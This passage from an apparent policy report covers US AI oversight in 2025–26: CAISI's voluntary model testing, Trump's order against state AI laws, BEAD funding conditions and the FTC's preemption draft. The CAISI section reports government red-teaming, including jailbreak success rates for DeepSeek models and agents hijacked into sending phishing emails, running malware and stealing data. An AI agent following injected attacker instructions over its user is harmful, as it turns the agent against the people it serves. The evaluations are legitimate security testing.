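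The president can impose this procurement test because he has far more latitude over what agencies buy than over what companies sell to everyone else. The test covers the slant of a model's answers, whereas CAISI mainly looks for dangerous capabilities and security flaws, so a model that was very good at writing malware could pass the procurement test.

### How CAISI works

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced the new name seven weeks before the plan, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported. But the institute had never been able to limit anyone, because its guidance was voluntary and it tested unreleased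 models only when developers gave it access.

The institute's mission changed less than its name did. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute's draft guidance had already covered much the same kinds of misuse. The word "demonstrable" seems to play down more speculative dangers, such as a model evading human control, which Biden had included in his definition of a reportable model. However, the July plan still gave CAISI a role in research on controlling AI systems.

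Lutnick also gave CAISI two jobs with a more commercial or geopolitical purpose. According to a House Science Committee (2026) hearing briefing, it became industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing and research, and was to lead evaluations comparing American systems with those of adversaries. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, saw continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he attributed the survival of the institute's "core mission" to support from both parties, industry and the public.

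CAISI depends on agreements with developers. It inherited those that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024 and renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not specify which terms of the older agreements had changed.

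Under these agreements, government staff can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do joint research with the developer. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals can hide what a model knows. For example, if the public version refused 97 of 100 questions about making a nerve agent, evaluators would learn that its safeguards mostly hold, but very little about its knowledge. If a version without safeguards answered 80 of the questions correctly, they would learn how much help a criminal might get by stealing the weights or finding a way around the refusals.

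The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Some of the best questions for measuring a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons would be secret, so officials could not send them to a company's ordinary servers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for such secure facilities in their 2025 submissions.

CAISI's staff lack some of the expertise that testing requires, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group from several agencies that began under Biden in November 2024. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the group. For example, a pathogen specialist from another department could judge whether a model's answer about a virus would help an attacker, which a computer scientist may be unable to do.

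By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. NIST did not break down the total, which may include several evaluations of the same model and tests of Chinese models already on the market. Readers therefore cannot tell from it how many American models CAISI examined before release, or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

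### What CAISI has published

The institute had published some results before it changed its name. In December 2024 it reported on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the 40 publicly available hacking challenges in one part of the evaluation. The best of the older models in the comparison solved 35%. Results like these show how much a new model adds to what attackers could already use, but not whether the gain is large enough to delay a release.

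CAISI's 30 September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek drew more attention. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concludes that the Chinese models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the evaluators compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all of them. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

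The security results were starker, judging by the figures in BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*:

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests obeyed under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards | 94% (its most secure model) | 8% |
| Likelihood of hijacking by malicious instructions | 12 times as high (R1-0528) | Baseline |
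| Rate of repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives | 4 times as high | Baseline |

Hijacking happens when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole data.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and retrain the model to stop refusing, so a determined criminal would not need a jailbreak. Of the American models in the comparison, only gpt-oss is open in the same way. The 94% figure therefore matters most to businesses that build products on DeepSeek's models and rely on the built-in safeguards. The hijacking figure matters to them too, but because it is a ratio, it does not show how often an attack succeeds.

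The choice of tests also reflected policy. Two months earlier the administration had asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party talking points, and CAISI called such models "adversary AI" in its report, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted. CAISI also had a reason to welcome the result, because its department's job includes promoting American business. But the gap in the jailbreak test is too large to be explained by a favourable choice of questions, and it is consistent with Anthropic's earlier findings on R1.

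CAISI did not need an agreement to test DeepSeek's models because they were already public. Its most detailed published findings are therefore about a company that never agreed to be tested. Most of what it has learned about unreleased American models remains private.

### Is testing by agreement enough?

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it provides much more access than the company reports Biden's order called for. Developers have commercial reasons to be wary of handing over an unprotected version of an unreleased product, but they may be more willing to give it to a partner than to a regulator looking for violations.

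Cooperation can also get flaws fixed quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff could combine them with a hijacking attack to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problems within one business day. A formal enforcement process would almost certainly have taken longer.

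The agreements also outlasted Biden's order. NIST says it drafted them to be flexible enough to keep up with AI, whereas a threshold fixed in law can go out of date. Anthropic's argument about sequence is reasonable, because a government that cannot yet test models well would struggle to write a good rule requiring tests.

The obvious weakness is that developers don't have to take part. As of 5 May 2026 NIST had named five developers with agreements, and Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, was not among them. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The companies that do take part also keep considerable control. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit every new model, to allow a minimum number of days for testing or to wait for the results.

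A bad result has no set consequence either. Suppose that two days before a launch, CAISI finds that a model can guide a novice through an attack on a water utility. CAISI has no pass mark and no power to stop the launch, so the developer could postpone it, add safeguards or go ahead as planned. Officials could warn the company privately, alert other agencies or publish the finding, but CAISI depends on companies' goodwill for its next test and so has a reason to be careful about embarrassing them. By contrast, a vendor whose chatbot breaks the rules of Executive Order 14319 can lose a federal contract.

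Defenders can answer that companies have strong reasons to act on a serious warning. A developer that ignored one would face lawsuits, angry customers and probably new legislation if its model were then used in an attack. This deterrent works best if the warning eventually becomes public, but CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations. It is also weaker for a company that is behind its rivals and under pressure to ship. Trump gave the security agencies a part in testing in June 2026, but he kept that framework voluntary too.

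OpenAI had proposed that developers give the government access to their models in exchange for relief from state law. By May 2026 five developers had promised access, but Congress had not granted the relief. Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress.

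## The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws after Congress had declined to block them. The clearest refusal was the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a moratorium on those laws from his budget bill.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

House Republicans had added the moratorium in May. Their version would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The House passed the bill by one vote.

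Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority if each provision affects federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on new BEAD broadband money, which states could receive only if they stopped enforcing their AI laws.

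The rewritten text led to a separate dispute over how much money a state would put at risk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the text applied to all $42.45 billion in the programme. It warned that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, would gain "numerous tools" to press states into compliance. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI published two commentaries in quick succession on whether the government could take back money it had already promised. They wrote the second, *The AI moratorium*, because the drafters had changed the text again, apparently at the request of the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the reconciliation rules.

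Cruz, Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, backed the moratorium, as did much of the technology industry. Lutnick said it would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the *New York Times* as too blunt. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected. The governors did not want Washington to take away their power to protect residents.

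Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected to the moratorium because she wanted to preserve children's online safety laws and her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt both kinds of law, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents replied that companies would use this condition to attack the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and led the amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

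The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the moratorium once they had lost. But the moratorium divided Republicans who sided with industry from those who cared more about states' rights, threatened broadband money that rural senators wanted, and offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

### From the leaked draft to the signed order

House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in November 2025, hoping to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Trump called for a single federal standard. A draft executive order leaked on 19 November. The news site Transformer posted it first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). Some Republican governors and members of Congress objected to the draft, and the White House held it back for about three weeks,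 during which the attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed. Trump signed the order on 11 December, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him.

Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* showed that the text on broadband money and on how to identify offending laws barely changed between the leaked draft and the signed order. Trump's staff softened the order by dropping a passage that criticised California's new safety law for frontier developers and by adding a list of subjects that any proposal to Congress must leave to the states.

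Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the order's main public advocate. The order also required officials to consult him or work with him on every main instruction except the broadband notice, including the choice of which state laws the Justice Department should challenge.

AI companies and investors campaigned for federal preemption of state AI laws, but it is unclear whether any company helped write the order. OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption in their submissions on the AI Action Plan. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured lighter, national rules.

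### The instructions, section by section

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register, opens with a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The rest is mostly instructions for opposing state laws that conflict with this policy.

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". A conflict with Trump's policy is not itself a legal reason for a judge to strike down a law. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026 and has since sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the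 state rewrote before any court ruled.

Under section 4, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones and those he thought the task force should challenge. Trump did not define "onerous", but he required the list to include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment's protection of speech.

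The second category leaves much to the Secretary's judgement. In the earlier invented example, a state requires frontier developers to publish safety test results ten days before release. Commerce could call this unconstitutional compelled speech and put the law on the list, even though no court had agreed. It could also treat the rule as an ordinary business disclosure, like a food label, and leave it off.

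**Broadband and other grants (section 5).** By the same date, NTIA had to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are what remains after a state has paid to build its networks. NTIA also had to explain in the notice how fragmented AI rules threaten the broadband programme.

Trump told other agencies to consider whether they could put similar conditions on their own discretionary grants. A state could qualify for such a grant by having no conflicting AI law, or by agreeing not to enforce any such law while it received the money. Conflicting laws include any that the task force has challenged, so a lawsuit could put a grant in doubt even if the state later won. The instruction on BEAD does not mention a non-enforcement agreement as a way to qualify.

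Section 6 required the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, within 90 days of the publication of the Commerce list. Section 7 required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers. The FTC missed the March deadline and voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a draft.

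**The proposal to Congress (section 8).** Trump asked Sacks and his science adviser to draft legislation preempting state laws that conflict with his policy. They were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
- computing and data centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits;
- the state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics, to be settled later.

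These exceptions apply only to the legislative proposal, which the White House released in March 2026. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but the order does not include that assurance.

### The list that did not appear

Commerce did not publish the list by 11 March 2026 and still had not six weeks later, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). No later publication is known, so the FCC's 90-day period has not begun.

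There are only hints about which laws a list might name. Trump gave one example in the order, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. In March 2026 NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the agency was looking at only a "handful" of laws that directly affect "the development and success of AI", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, pressed for a broader approach in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, urging Commerce to consider how state rules burden American competition with China. They also complained that New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, made the state a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global.

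The guidance on broadband money is late too. NTIA postponed it in March, saying it needed time to review comments. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that in April Lutnick told senators to expect a plan within two months, and in June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised one "this summer". On 3 September NTIA issued a notice, but it covered only a new round of network building for homes that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses of the money, and the AI condition, to "subsequent guidance". *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators from both parties complained about the delay in late September.

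### How much money is at stake

Congress gave BEAD $42.45 billion in 2021. In June 2025 the Trump administration rewrote the programme's rules to favour cheaper projects and made states run another round of bidding, under what it called the "Benefit of the Bargain". Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that NTIA had approved the building plans of all 56 states and territories by September 2026 and expected about $21 billion to remain, almost half the total.

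The condition could affect at most that amount, because only states with listed laws would lose eligibility. The sums can still be large for individual states. Michigan is waiting for more than half a billion dollars, according to KMUW's *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (2026), and New Mexico for $293 million, according to News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*. The government has released only $57 million of Nebraska's initial award of $405 million, according to Bamer's *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*.

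| State | Money left after network building | Approximate share of its BEAD money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | $900 million | 53% | Broadband Breakfast |
| Michigan | More than $500 million | A third | KMUW |
| Nebraska | $348 million | 86% | Bamer |
| New Mexico | $293 million | 43% | News From The States |
| New Hampshire | Nearly $200 million | 90% | Keith |

No state is known to have lost any of this money because of an AI law. In June 2026 the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had withheld funds (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026). But states without AI laws had not received their leftover money either. NTIA had withdrawn its approval for all non-deployment spending in June 2025, six months before Trump signed the order, so the AI condition alone does not explain the delay.

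The September notice may also have weakened the threat. States can now spend some of the remaining money on building more networks, and Trump's condition covers only non-deployment funds. Under the published terms, a state with an onerous law could apparently still join the new round of building, though NTIA will cap the amount each state can use.

### Missouri, step by step

In the spring of 2026 Missouri's legislature debated a bill by Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, to make sure that a person or company was always legally responsible for harm that an AI model caused. Missouri has a BEAD allocation of $1.7 billion and plans to spend $800 million of it on building networks. If the bill became law, the order would work as follows:

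1. Commerce would decide whether the law was onerous. Nicola's bill requires no change to a model's answers and no disclosure, so Commerce would not have to list it. It could still do so on the ground that broad liability is more than "minimally burdensome".
2. If Commerce listed the law, NTIA would declare Missouri ineligible for its non-deployment funds, worth up to $900 million. The $800 million for building would be safe.
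3. Other federal agencies could ask Missouri to stop enforcing the law in return for discretionary grants, if the statutes behind those grants allowed it.
4. Missouri could then repeal or amend the law, give up the money, or sue.

Before Commerce had taken the first step under the order, Missouri's legislators were already worried about losing federal money. "It will literally cost us $900 million," said Louis Riggs, a Republican state representative. Nicola said he would ask the White House for feedback on his bill to reassure his colleagues. Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, had expected states to push for a definition of "onerous", but thought some might not fight, to get their money quickly, according to Fierce Network.

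Louisiana lawmakers also backed away from AI legislation, withdrawing or stopping work on four bills after the office of Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican, told them that the White House opposed the bills. Josh Fleig, a Louisiana economic development official, summarised the federal message as an instruction not to pass "a bunch of restrictive AI laws", BizMagSB reported. It is hard to separate fear of losing money from Republican loyalty to Trump in a case like this.

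Other states were less cautious. Legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent". The threat seems to have worked best where legislators already wanted to please the White House or where the bill had weak support.

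### Is the condition lawful?

A state that lost money would first question whether Congress had authorised the condition, as in the sanctuary cities case. Trump cited two parts of the BEAD statute, one on how NTIA reviews states' plans and another on how states may spend the money. The government can point out that Congress told NTIA to judge whether spending plans served the public interest and gave it some discretion over permitted uses. A state can answer that Congress divided the money by a formula, based largely on how many homes lack service, and did not mention AI laws. NTIA's discretion over how the money is used does not obviously let it decide which states should receive it.

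The failed moratorium would probably come up in court too. A state could cite *Youngstown* and argue that Trump had defied the will of Congress, because the Senate had voted down a BEAD condition on AI laws five months before he ordered one. The government could reply that voting down a proposal does not prohibit it, and judges are often reluctant to draw conclusions from failed bills.

If Congress did authorise the condition, the condition would still have to meet the Supreme Court's limits on the spending power. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said that a condition must be clear and must relate to the programme's purpose, and warned that an offer of money could be so large that it amounted to compulsion.

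States must have clear notice of the conditions attached to federal money when they accept it. In *Pennhurst* (1981) the Court held that the federal government cannot surprise them with new conditions afterwards. Congress created BEAD four years before Trump's order, and states had already designed their programmes by then. The vagueness of the word "onerous" adds to the problem. At a hearing in April 2026 Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Lutnick whether the standard was simply not to legislate on AI. Lutnick answered that everyone should work together on "best practices", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’* (2026).

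The government's best reply is that the guidance will make the condition clear. A state could see the list and decide whether to keep its law before taking any non-deployment money. But in 2023 the Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar argument about a pandemic relief law that stopped states from using federal aid to pay for tax cuts. It held that the Treasury could not use a regulation to fix a condition that Congress had left too vague.

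A funding condition must relate to the programme it is attached to, but the link need not be close. In *Dole* the Court accepted that a drinking age was related to safe highways. Trump seems to have had this test in mind when he told NTIA to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the "growth of AI applications reliant on high-speed networks". The argument is that people want fast connections partly to use AI, so laws that slow AI also reduce the value of the networks. This might satisfy a lenient judge, but a state law requiring a frontier developer to publish its safety policy has no visible effect on the cost of laying cable in rural areas or on whether people there subscribe.

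NTIA already attaches another condition to BEAD money, which is more closely connected because it concerns the companies that build the networks. States must agree not to enforce laws on broadband prices or net neutrality (the equal treatment of all internet traffic) against companies in the programme. Even this condition has caused a serious dispute in California, which had until 1 November 2026 to accept a $1.42 billion grant that would stop it from enforcing its internet rules for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). The state's utility regulator wrote to NTIA about the conditions, but the agency did not change its position (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

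Coercion is the weakest argument for the states. The Court has struck down a federal funding condition as coercive only once, in 2012, when Congress threatened to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if it refused to expand the programme. That money was more than 10% of an average state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". In *Dole* the loss was less than half of 1% of the state's budget. Missouri's $900 million is a one-off sum, equal to roughly 2% of one year's state budget. The state would keep its construction money and lose funds it has never received.

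The states' best arguments are that Congress did not authorise the condition and that nobody could have known about it when BEAD began. No court has ruled on either. A state would struggle to bring a case until NTIA applied the condition, so by delaying, NTIA has kept the threat in place without having to defend it in court. Trump's qualification "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" also gives government lawyers room to argue that the agency will stay within the statute.

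### The arguments over state AI laws

The administration mainly argues that companies cannot comply with "50 different regulatory regimes", and that start-ups suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the result an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than in the previous year, according to the tracking firm MultiState's count, which S&P Global cited. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) noted that California had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, so it had the most to lose from the order.

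But the number of laws is a poor measure of how much they conflict. Many cover separate subjects, such as chatbots for children or the use of AI in hiring. The frontier safety laws are similar to one another, because Illinois legislators borrowed from the California and New York laws and then added the audit. These laws apply mainly to the largest developers, so the argument about start-ups is weak for them. It is stronger for a law like Colorado's original act, which covered many ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions about people.

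Trump's second complaint was that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. A developer releases one model for the whole country, so New York's rules may in practice govern a company in Texas. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or place a clearly excessive burden on it, but an effect on companies in other states is not enough by itself. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

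The third argument is competition with China. Trump said that letting states complicate the rules for an industry that drives the economy was too risky in that race. State rules could do real harm if they delayed American models by months. But Trump gave no evidence of such a delay in the order, and he credited his policies with bringing in "trillions of dollars of investments" in a year when states were passing AI laws at a record rate.

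Critics have attacked the order's legal basis more than its economics. The day after the signing, Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), criticised news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked state laws, arguing that he has no power to do so. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made the same point and called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Masnick and Butler were right that state laws remained in force, but Missouri's debate suggests that a threat can influence legislators even when its legal basis is doubtful.

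The critics' other main objection is that Trump set no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. He did not require developers to test their models, publish safety policies or report incidents. The closest the order comes is telling the FCC to consider a disclosure standard, a step that depends on a list Commerce has not published. Evans and Langworthy replied in their letter that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. Laws against fraud, for example, apply whether or not the fraudster uses AI. But such laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, whereas California's frontier law requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks in advance. If the task force persuaded a court to strike down California's law, no federal requirement would replace it.

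## The FTC and FCC claims to override state law

Trump's December 2025 order also assigned tasks to two regulators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television services. Both can make binding rules, which may override state law, but neither has made one on AI. The FTC has published a draft policy statement, and the FCC has asked the public for legal theories.

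### The FTC's draft

Trump told the FTC to use the federal ban on deception against state laws that change a model's truthful answers. The ban is in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a nine-page draft. Trump had dismissed the Commission's two Democrats in March 2025.

In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's AI Act appears to "coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models", and that federal law "impliedly" overrides such an act wherever the two conflict. The reasoning behind this claim has five steps:

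1. AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers believe them, and mostly act on the answers without checking.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal therefore misleads consumers about something important to them, which Section 5 forbids.
4. State laws can push companies into such steering, and Congress put no exception in the FTC Act for deception that a state requires.
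5. A state law that requires deception conflicts with the Act, so the Act overrides it.

The FTC gives the example of a company that trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions, without telling users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that the FTC would act against deliberate design choices, not "hallucinations", the false answers that models give because of technical limits. A company could still face FTC action for understating how often its models hallucinate.

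### What the companies promised

The FTC used advertising as its evidence of a promise. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC quoted Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". xAI's phrase suits the theory well, but Anthropic promised safety alongside accuracy without saying which would take priority if the two conflicted.

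The FTC also cited a finding that more than 90% of users do not check a model's answers further. This shows that people rely on AI, which makes a hidden bias more serious, but it does not show what they think the developer designed the model to do. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, argued that AI's integrity is a matter of consumer protection because people use it for financial, legal and medical guidance.

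Few commenters would dispute that Section 5 covers AI. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products "enjoy no exemption" and cited cases such as the one against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as a replacement for a human lawyer. That was a specific claim the FTC could check. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, noted that the FTC's recent AI cases were about deceptive claims of this kind. An implied promise of neutrality is much harder to prove or disprove.

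### Whether a state law can compel deception

Colorado's original act targeted algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, in which a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if it never mentions the group. The state replaced the act in May 2026, but the FTC wrote in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because companies could still be liable when a customer's use of their product leads to discrimination.

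Suppose a company sells software that predicts which job applicants will stay for at least a year. With home postcodes in the data, the software is right 72% of the time, but it rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. Without postcodes, it is right 70% of the time and the gap shrinks. The company drops postcodes to avoid liability under a state bias law but still advertises "the most accurate predictions possible". On these facts, the FTC has a reasonable case that the company is misleading employers.

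But the company could comply with the bias law and deceive nobody by telling employers that it changed the predictions. Although the state pushed it to change them, the company itself chose to keep quiet about it. The FTC accepts that disclosure can solve the problem, although it wants something more prominent than a line in the terms of service. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes a clear and persistent notice as one way to obey both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's. The FTC's theory therefore works only against a state law that forbids the notice or makes an honest one impracticable, and the FTC has not shown that Colorado's does either.

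This is the weakest step in the argument, and several critics criticized it. The civil liberties group EPIC (2026) told the FTC that it had not shown how obeying a state law is deceptive. The FTC is right that a company cannot excuse deception by pointing to state law, but that rule makes the company liable without overriding the state law.

Federal employment law creates the same pressure. Congress wrote disparate impact claims into it in 1991, so an employer may have to drop a selection method that predicts performance reasonably well if a less discriminatory one would also meet its needs. It would be odd to read the FTC Act as treating a similar state rule as a requirement to deceive.

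Government lawyers could instead argue obstacle preemption, which does not require a direct contradiction between federal and state law. Arnold & Porter outlined one possible argument, that state laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. The government would struggle to show that Congress intended Section 5 to displace state rules. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* notes that the section neither expressly preempts state law nor occupies the field of consumer protection, where states have long had their own laws.

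### How much the FTC's opinion would count

A policy statement tells the public how an agency plans to use its powers. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, observes that it is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. It cannot override a state law by itself. The FTC's lawyers would answer that it does not need to, because the state law conflicts with Section 5, which is a statute. The dispute then depends on what Section 5 means and how much weight a judge should give the FTC's interpretation.

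*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is the main precedent on how much weight courts give an agency's view of preemption. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and won damages in state court because the label's warning was inadequate. The manufacturer argued that federal approval of the label protected it from liability, and the Food and Drug Administration had taken a similar position in the introduction to a 2006 regulation. The Supreme Court gave the agency's opinion no weight. It held that agencies have no special authority to decide whether federal law preempts state law unless Congress gives it to them. Judges may consider an agency's account of how state law affects a federal programme, but the weight they give it depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is.

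The FTC has avoided one of the drug agency's mistakes by asking for comments on its view. Its argument is weaker than its procedure, as the postcode example shows. Kevin Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, argued that the Commission had made no real case for implied preemption.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court removed another source of support for these claims. For forty years courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge might still respect the FTC's long experience of what misleads consumers, but that experience does not extend to which laws a state may pass.

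Even a binding FTC rule might not override state law. In 1989 the FTC issued a rule against state restrictions on how optometrists could run their businesses, on the grounds that the restrictions were unfair to consumers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down a year later because Congress had not clearly given the FTC power over states acting as sovereigns. The FTC can argue that the case is different because it now accuses companies of deception, whereas it then accused states of unfairness. But the practical aim is again to stop a state from enforcing its own law.

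### The comments and the draft's status

In late July, the Federal Register listed 40 comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and several of the longest arrived on the last day for comments, 31 July. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the Commission to withdraw the draft. So did the digital rights group EFF (2026), in a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. They argued that the FTC would judge which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment.

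The FTC will probably reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. That argument works for an advertisement that promises neutrality, but it is less convincing if officials have to decide which answers to a political question are "distorted". Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that the FTC never clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives".

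The joint comment also warned of "jawboning", in which officials use informal pressure to get what they could not lawfully order. Such pressure may be the draft's main effect. The FTC can investigate a company without first establishing that federal law preempts state law, and a developer might weaken its bias controls to avoid the expense of an investigation. Companies also face pressure from Colorado, which can seek up to $20,000 per violation once its new law takes effect in January 2027.

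The FTC is not known to have adopted the statement, which Broadband Breakfast still called "proposed" on 29 November 2026. No court has ruled on the theory.

### The FCC's question about state AI laws

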